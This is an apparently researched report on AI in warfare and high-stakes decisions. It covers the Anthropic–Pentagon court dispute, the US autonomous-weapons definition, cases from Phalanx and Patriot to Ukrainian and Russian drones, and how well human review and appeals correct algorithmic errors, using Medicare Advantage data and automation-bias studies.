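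Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case in more general terms. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations that depend on its product if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable worry for a commander, even if the supplier means well. It applies less to a model already in use, because Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it and could only have changed later versions.

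### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California the case went to Judge Lin, who is also hearing the Workday lawsuit. In March she temporarily blocked the government's measures (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

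The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under a broader procurement law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

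That case largely depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges did not think the Pentagon could keep using an old version indefinitely.

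Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as referring to subversive and deceptive acts, because the same list in the law includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could turn a law against malicious actors into a way to pressure suppliers.

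The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it had excluded a supplier that refused an essential contract term. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

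### Who sets the limits

On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply AI for classified networks, although CSIS could not tell which of their models would run in Maven. Michael said replacing Claude was difficult because the Pentagon had depended on a single AI vendor, and that it would never do so again.

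This dependence gave Anthropic much of its influence. While Claude was the only such model in Maven, a refusal by the company was fairly close to the veto Hegseth objected to. Once the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can switch to another. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being called a national security threat.

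Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's restrictions, they would probably not have protected the school in Minab. The strike did not involve surveillance of Americans, and if a person approved it, it was not autonomous warfare. The military's own rules mattered more there, such as how old a record may be before someone has to check it and whether a specialist in civilian harm must see the target.

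Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the limits come from legislation and the Pentagon's own policies. The Pentagon can rewrite those policies, including the one on autonomous weapons. A good argument for leaving the matter to the government is that voters can replace a government but not the head of an AI company, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But voters and legislators can judge those decisions only if they know about them. In October Representative Jason Crow was still asking Hegseth when the Minab findings would come out, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

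## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and, at least officially, a person ordered each strike. Some weapons find and attack targets without such an order once a soldier has launched them or switched them on.

### The definition in Directive 3000.09

States have discussed a treaty on these weapons for years without agreeing on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The most widely cited definition comes from Directive 3000.09, a US policy that dates from 2012. The updated version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes systems with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches the weapon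 and can stop it.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by deciding where to send the weapon and what kind of object it may hit. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" is still ambiguous, especially where jamming cuts the link to the operator.

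On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or left less to operators' judgment. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

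The word "autonomous" often has a looser meaning than it does in the directive. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes its task as bringing together the military's scattered drone programmes. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control has no crew on board, but it does not select targets itself.

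### Selecting a target and following one

Selecting a target means deciding that a particular person or object is to be attacked. A weapon that only pursues a target someone has already chosen is semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with autonomous ones.

A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. The soldier who buried it chose the place but not the victim, and nobody intervenes afterwards, so it seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive leaves mines out. A mine arguably doesn't select a target, because it cannot tell one person from another, but the harm to the victim is the same. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI, as a Pentagon official acknowledged to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

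A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile chooses an enemy aircraft, and the missile follows the heat of that aircraft's engine. The missile is semi-autonomous, even if it goes astray and hits a different aircraft.

A drone that loses its radio link is harder to classify. If an operator marks a truck on the screen, the link fails, and the drone follows the truck and hits it, a person selected the target. If the link fails ten seconds earlier, before the operator has marked anything, and the drone picks out and hits the same truck, its software selected the target, though the wreckage would look the same.

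The directive also allows an operator to select a specific group of targets. This is reasonable for a column of tanks that the operator can see, but much less so for "any military vehicle in this square" when the operator doesn't know what is there. The directive sets no limit on how large an area can be and still count as a selection.

### Why missile defence came first

Navies adopted weapons that select their own targets long before modern AI. The Phalanx, in US service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it detects approaching objects, determines from their speed and path which are threats, and fires at those. The crew can switch it off but does not approve each burst.

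The main reason for letting a ship's gun fire at missiles without human approval is speed. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, too little time for a sailor to study a screen and ask for permission, and the crew may die if the gun fails to fire. There were also fairly good reasons to expect few mistakes. Hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship that fast, and a missile has nobody inside. The gun also has a short range and stays on a ship whose crew knows what is nearby.

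Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people.

The Phalanx has still made mistakes. The Pentagon's *Depleted Uranium in the Gulf* (2000) records one from 1991, when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, in response to an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby US frigate locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

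### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or let it fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile of the kind that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were too broad for those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's electronic request for identification got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats, with too little on spotting false alarms. They fired in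 what they believed was self-defence.

A person therefore approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, with little information except the computer's mistaken label. In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, the battery was in automatic mode and its screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the battery's crew to ready the launchers, and the system then fired.

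In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly and that batteries had too little information about the air traffic around them. The Army had also trained operators to trust the software, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile would have done so about four times. The board wanted operators to have more control.

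The 2012 directive calls such cases "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's list of possible causes, which includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed around 1990, brought this kind of autonomy to attack. It flies to an area, circles until it detects a radar signal it is programmed to attack, and dives on the source. Whoever launches it may not know where the radar is, or whether there is one. It fits the US definition well, yet it has caused much less alarm than recent drones, probably because it looks for military equipment with a distinctive signal. But the signal doesn't show whether there are technicians beside the antenna or houses around it, so someone has to consider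 this before the launch.

In 2021 several news outlets reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to attack people on its own. They relied on a March report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the country's arms embargo. The panel wrote that in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, using drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter. It said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

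The passage describes the weapon's capabilities more than its actual use. The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 selected the target, or anyone killed in such an attack. It also did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. Wreckage can show that a drone was in Libya, but not whether an operator had marked its target. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that refutes him.

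### What terminal guidance settles

The war in Ukraine provides far more evidence. In terminal guidance, a weapon steers itself over the last stretch to its target. The operator finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it, and the software tracks it as the drone approaches. Ukrainian troops were already using drones that flew the last few hundred metres this way in late 2025, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

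The operator has chosen what to attack, but the software largely determines whether the drone hits it. The software can also steer the drone into something else, which in a town could be a bus. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from early 2024 of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

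The best-known figures on effectiveness come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that autonomous navigation, including over the final approach, raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from almost seven to 1.3. This roughly matches CSIS's statement that one or two drones now often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine.

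CSIS based its paper on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so these are estimates from people who use or sell the technology, not trial results. CSIS also notes that the drones are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". The improvement may not apply to every type of drone. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones but was still "raw" on the small ones used along the front.

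Even an accurate hit rate would not measure whether the drone was aimed at the right target. A higher hit rate also means more hits on ambulances that operators mistake for army trucks.

### Thousands of guided strikes in 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. By 2026 it was using that many Hornet loitering munitions in three months. The Hornet comes from a US company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, which would mean more than 50 such strikes a day.

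Ukraine's defence ministry has described how drones of this kind work (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). An operator flies the drone to a designated area. The software then takes over, compares the camera's view with patterns of military equipment, marks a match and steers the drone into it.

On this description, a person chooses the area and the software chooses the vehicle, which fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. But the ministry may have left out a step where an operator confirms the target. CSIS found that people in the Ukrainian forces still made the decisions to attack, but its research predates the Hornet figures by more than a year. If nobody confirms the targets, software has probably already selected thousands of them.

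In some of the strikes, the drones will not have selected their own targets. According to Rozouvan, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones hitting Russia follow pre-programmed routes. Such a drone can fly to a fuel depot, for example, using a position that planners entered before launch.

There is no public data on how often the software marks the wrong thing as a target. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). In the same article, the founder of a German company said his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's confidence in its own identifications, which can be high even when they are wrong.

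The error rate also depends on where the drone goes. Suppose 20 military and 80 civilian trucks use a road in a day, and the software recognises 80% of the military trucks but mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. It will mark 16 military trucks and four civilian ones, so one marked truck in five is civilian. On a road that only the army uses, the same software would mark no civilian trucks. Ukraine now sends these drones up to 200 km behind the front, where civilians also drive, so the person who chooses the area still greatly influences who dies.

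### The report of a "Terminator" test

In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in selecting the targets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies the source of these reports as a single *New Scientist* article, published on 10 June. Its author, Matthew Sparkes, heard the account from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

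Kokhanovskyy said that the test took place two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). The drones sent back no video, so people flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the dead included "a couple of soldiers" and that a truck had been destroyed.

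Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Officially, it does not use systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack on people. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he has an interest in making the technology look effective. But he was admitting to something his own government says it forbids, so he is somewhat less likely to have made it up.

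The account is plausible, since everything it describes was possible with 2024 technology. But it comes from one witness, and the later flight could show only that men were dead, not which weapon had killed them or whether any had been trying to surrender. Footage from that flight or the unit's records would make the case much stronger.

These were probably not the first such deaths. Mines have long killed people without anyone choosing the victim, and the F/A-18 pilot died in 2003 after a Patriot fired in automatic mode. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) also mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles without human help. The vehicles may have had people in them.

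### How common full autonomy is

Most specialists describe full autonomy as rare. CSIS concluded that it was not yet present on the battlefield. Euromaidan Press spoke to more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in spring 2026 and reported that weapons that navigate, find, select and strike entirely by themselves did not yet exist. However, one interviewee, an AI instructor who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

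His version fits the evidence better. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side was using AI drones at scale, but it described a Russian drone, reportedly launched 30 to 50 times a day in tests, that selected targets without needing an operator's approval. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's forces shoot down Russia's new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region* attributes a similar ability to the Russian V2U. These reports rely largely on Ukrainian examinations of captured or downed drones, which can establish what the equipment allows more easily than what happened on a particular flight.

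The disagreement is partly about what "full autonomy" means. If it means that a weapon can handle any target in any weather as well as a good pilot can, such a weapon probably does not exist. The US definition requires much less. A drone that reliably recognises only one type of truck, and attacks the first one it finds, meets it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which summarised a New York Times investigation.

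Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says that the drone could operate without components for remote piloting. Human operators sent it towards the area, and AI reportedly picked the object to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system, which probably overstates the software's role. According to The Insider's summary of the same investigation, the operators directed the drone to that petrol station, and the software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose what to hit there. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded.

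People therefore decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision put Bubynets in danger. The software selected a tank, but the drone missed it. A pilot with a live picture might have seen Bubynets and turned away, or might have steered past the building, hit the propane and killed more people. Autonomy removed the chance that someone would call off the attack, but that chance may have been small, since the operators were willing to send the drone there.

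### How jamming pushes towards autonomy

An operator controls an ordinary drone by radio, and both armies jam each other's signals. Once the link fails, nobody can approve an attack, so a rule that a person must confirm every target makes the drone useless unless the operator has already marked the target. As jamming improves, drones lose contact further from their targets, so the software has to fly more of the route alone and eventually has to find the target too.

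Ukraine also has too few soldiers. CSIS found that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. The National Guard developer said one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. A person watching five drones approach five targets will have less time to reconsider each strike, even if the links to all the drones work.

An army can sometimes overcome jamming without making its drones autonomous. When machine vision disappointed both armies in 2024 and early 2025, they turned successfully to drones that the operator controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. These cables have drawbacks of their own.

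Fear of killing one's own side also limits the use of automatic firing. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It told the BBC that it does not offer automatic firing because the software might not distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian, who may be wearing the same uniform. The company could enable the feature but said it first needed more experience to know when that would be safe.

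Such experience is difficult to collect from weapons that fly without a communications link. Small Wars Journal notes that they may leave no operator logs or video. If such a drone kills a farmer instead of a soldier, the army that launched it may never find out, and its error rates would then omit the mistake.

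## What human review and appeals correct

When an institution says that a human reviewer makes the final decision, it implies that the reviewer would catch the machine's mistakes. If the reviewer misses one, the person affected can sometimes appeal. How well review and appeals protect people depends on a few numbers, and institutions publish only some of them.

### How many mistakes remain

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 refusals, and 20% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch a tenth of the 200 mistakes, which leaves 180. Of the 180 people affected, 12% appeal and 80% of those win, so appeals correct about 17 mistakes and leave about 163 uncorrected.

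The general formula for the number of wrong outcomes left standing is

N × e × (1 − d) × (1 − a × r)

where N is the number of adverse outputs and e is the share of them that are wrong. Reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. People appeal a share a of those that remain, and a share r of these appeals succeed. The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time, with N at 1,000 and e at 0.2 throughout.

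| Situation | d | a | r | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 163 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1 | 158 |
| Three times as many people appeal | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Reviewers catch half the mistakes | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 90 |
| Nobody appeals | 0.1 | 0 | – | 180 |
| Nobody reviews or appeals | 0 | 0 | – | 200 |

Deciding appeals more generously barely helps, because most people never file one. Better human review helps much more, because it doesn't require the affected person to act.

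A rejected job applicant usually never learns that the software misread a date, so there is no appeal and 180 of the 200 mistakes stand. If the recruiter also doesn't open the low-ranked applications, all 200 mistakes stand.

An appeal also cannot help someone a strike has killed. With the same figures, 180 people would die by mistake, along with some of those near them. One officer described 20-second checks for Lavender, which would suggest a low d. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide are likely incorrect, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They do not estimate how many mistakes the checks caught.

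The calculation counts a correction that comes months late as a full correction. It also leaves out the errors reviewers introduce by changing correct outputs.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best national figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, because its private insurers must report them to the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials and left about 3.7 million unchanged. The American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025) reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, with almost the same rates of appeal and reversal.

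In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. It covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers have about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). They denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

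Half of the requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. It denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because it forecasts how long a stay should last and the inspector general examined decisions about whether to admit patients. But if a company reverses nearly every appealed denial, it is hard to believe that the first review was careful.

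The last column of the table multiplies the two before it. Traditional Medicare required prior authorization for only a few services in 2022.

| Requests | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
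| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

A high reversal rate costs an insurer fairly little. At the skilled nursing average, an insurer reverses almost every denial that is appealed, yet still avoids paying for 829 of every 1,000 admissions it denies. None of these figures separates denials that software influenced from other denials, so they show how well appeals work in general.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

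Appeals overturned about 17% of all skilled nursing denials, because someone appealed 18% of the denials and 95% of those were overturned. In a letter to the head of Medicare published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), 31 members of Congress incorrectly wrote that the inspector general had found 95% of denied requests for post-acute care overturned.

A patient with a strong case and a doctor willing to write a letter is more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can differ greatly from the share of all denials that were wrong. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and 50 of the people wrongly denied appeal, along with 10 of the people rightly denied. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 50 of 60, or 83%, although only 20% of its denials were wrong. If 800 of the denials were wrong and the same 60 people appealed, the reversal rate would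 still be 83%.

A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents the doctor supplied later.

Insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials in 2024, and nobody appealed 88.5% of them. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the unappealed ones were wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were.

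Narrowing this range requires examining denials that nobody appealed. In 2022 HHS OIG published a review of 250 prior authorization denials, randomly sampled from those that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read all the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. The reviewers estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate could easily be off by four percentage points, but it is far below the reversal rate, which was above 80% that year.

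These figures also give a rough idea of how well appeals work. KFF reports that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019. Of every 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong, people appealed 75, and insurers reversed at least 60. If all 60 were among the 130, appeals corrected nearly half of the mistakes. That is much better than the tenth corrected in the example above, which assumed that people with a wrong denial appeal no more often than anyone else. The true proportion was probably lower, since some of the 60 will have been denied for missing paperwork. Appeals may therefore correct a considerably larger share of mistakes than the low appeal rate suggests, while still missing more than half.

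Reversal rates are a poor way to compare insurers. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%. An insurer that reverses 14% may have made better initial decisions, or it may be more reluctant to admit mistakes.

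### Experiments on automation bias

Insurers do not publish how many of their software's mistakes human reviewers catch. Researchers can measure this in experiments, because they decide which advice is wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the military experiments, which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After answering, they usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

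Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, people who knew the least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, though switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

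Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the experiment with Samotin on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate how readily participants followed wrong advice, because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

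West Point's training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest. But the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%. The original difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Both groups did fairly well as reviewers, resisting most of the wrong advice, but the conditions were favourable. They committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the evidence was a picture they could check in a few seconds.

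Reviewing job applications is harder. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, to test whether participants were paying attention. Each person did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 tasks.

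Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. For high-status jobs, they favoured white candidates 75% of the time when the AI recommended white candidates about 74% of the time, 90% when it recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor.

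The participants were online volunteers, and most had little or no experience of hiring. The candidates were about equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. The result may therefore make human judgment look worse than it is, but it also points to a limit of case-by-case review. If a tool always prefers the white candidate when two are equally qualified, each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer would have to compare hundreds of recommendations to notice the pattern, which an auditor with the data could do far more easily.

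Results from professionals are mixed. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI and judges, reports on a test of a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend before trial or miss a court date. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The 30% override rate does not show whether the overrides were right, even though it would look like active review.

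Human reviewers may help least when the software is least accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm intervened less often on its least accurate recommendations. But it also cites recent work in real institutions suggesting that expert judgment can correct an algorithm.

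*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that studies of oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks or offered only theory. A real claims reviewer has more experience than a volunteer, but also has a quota, a manager and another 200 files to get through, so experiments could underestimate or overestimate how well real reviewers correct errors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

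If reviewers miss most mistakes, a rule requiring human review could do harm by making a bad tool seem safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

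Green argues that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is mistaken. An agency might buy a tool it would never allow to decide alone, assuming that its staff will catch the errors. If they can't, the errors reach the public, and the human review creates a false sense of security.

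One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences, and there is then no reason to use it.

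He also argues that human oversight shifts the blame to the people using the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and both the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the résumé experiment, made a similar point in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). She said she did not want to put all the responsibility on people who use AI.

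Green would keep the reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and to obtain public approval before using it. He thinks an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that is too inaccurate to use without constant correction.

His argument about blame is convincing even if review works moderately well. Reviewers who catch half of 200 mistakes still miss 100, and they may be blamed for all of those. His argument about false security depends more on how badly reviewers perform, and some evidence shows them doing better than his overall conclusion suggests.

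### When reviewers do catch mistakes

The best evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 by predicted risk to the children. The county later discovered that the tool had sometimes miscalculated its inputs and displayed the wrong score.

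De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with those the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. This was true even in cases the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, which staff could close only with a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges the finding but gives more weight to studies that point the other way.

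The study is limited because many of the errors were small, and because it judged scores against what the tool should have calculated, not against what later happened to the child. But the employees were making real decisions and did not know that anyone would study their response to the fault.

They could also notice when a score did not fit, because they heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records. The people in the aircraft experiment could likewise look at the aircraft. But the Cigna doctors who signed PxDx denials in batches did not open the patients' files, and more time would have helped them only if they had used it to read them.

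*Man and machine* supports this explanation with evidence from a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm. When researchers gave a statistical model more information, its predictions of those judges' decisions improved, while its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions got worse. The better judges therefore seem to have used information that the others ignored or misread.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested participants examining tissue samples with AI assistance and found that time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, though the researchers thought this might be partly because of how they simulated time pressure. Time pressure did make the resulting errors more severe. How much time a reviewer needs depends on the task, since ten seconds is enough to compare an aircraft's tail with a picture but not to read a medical history.

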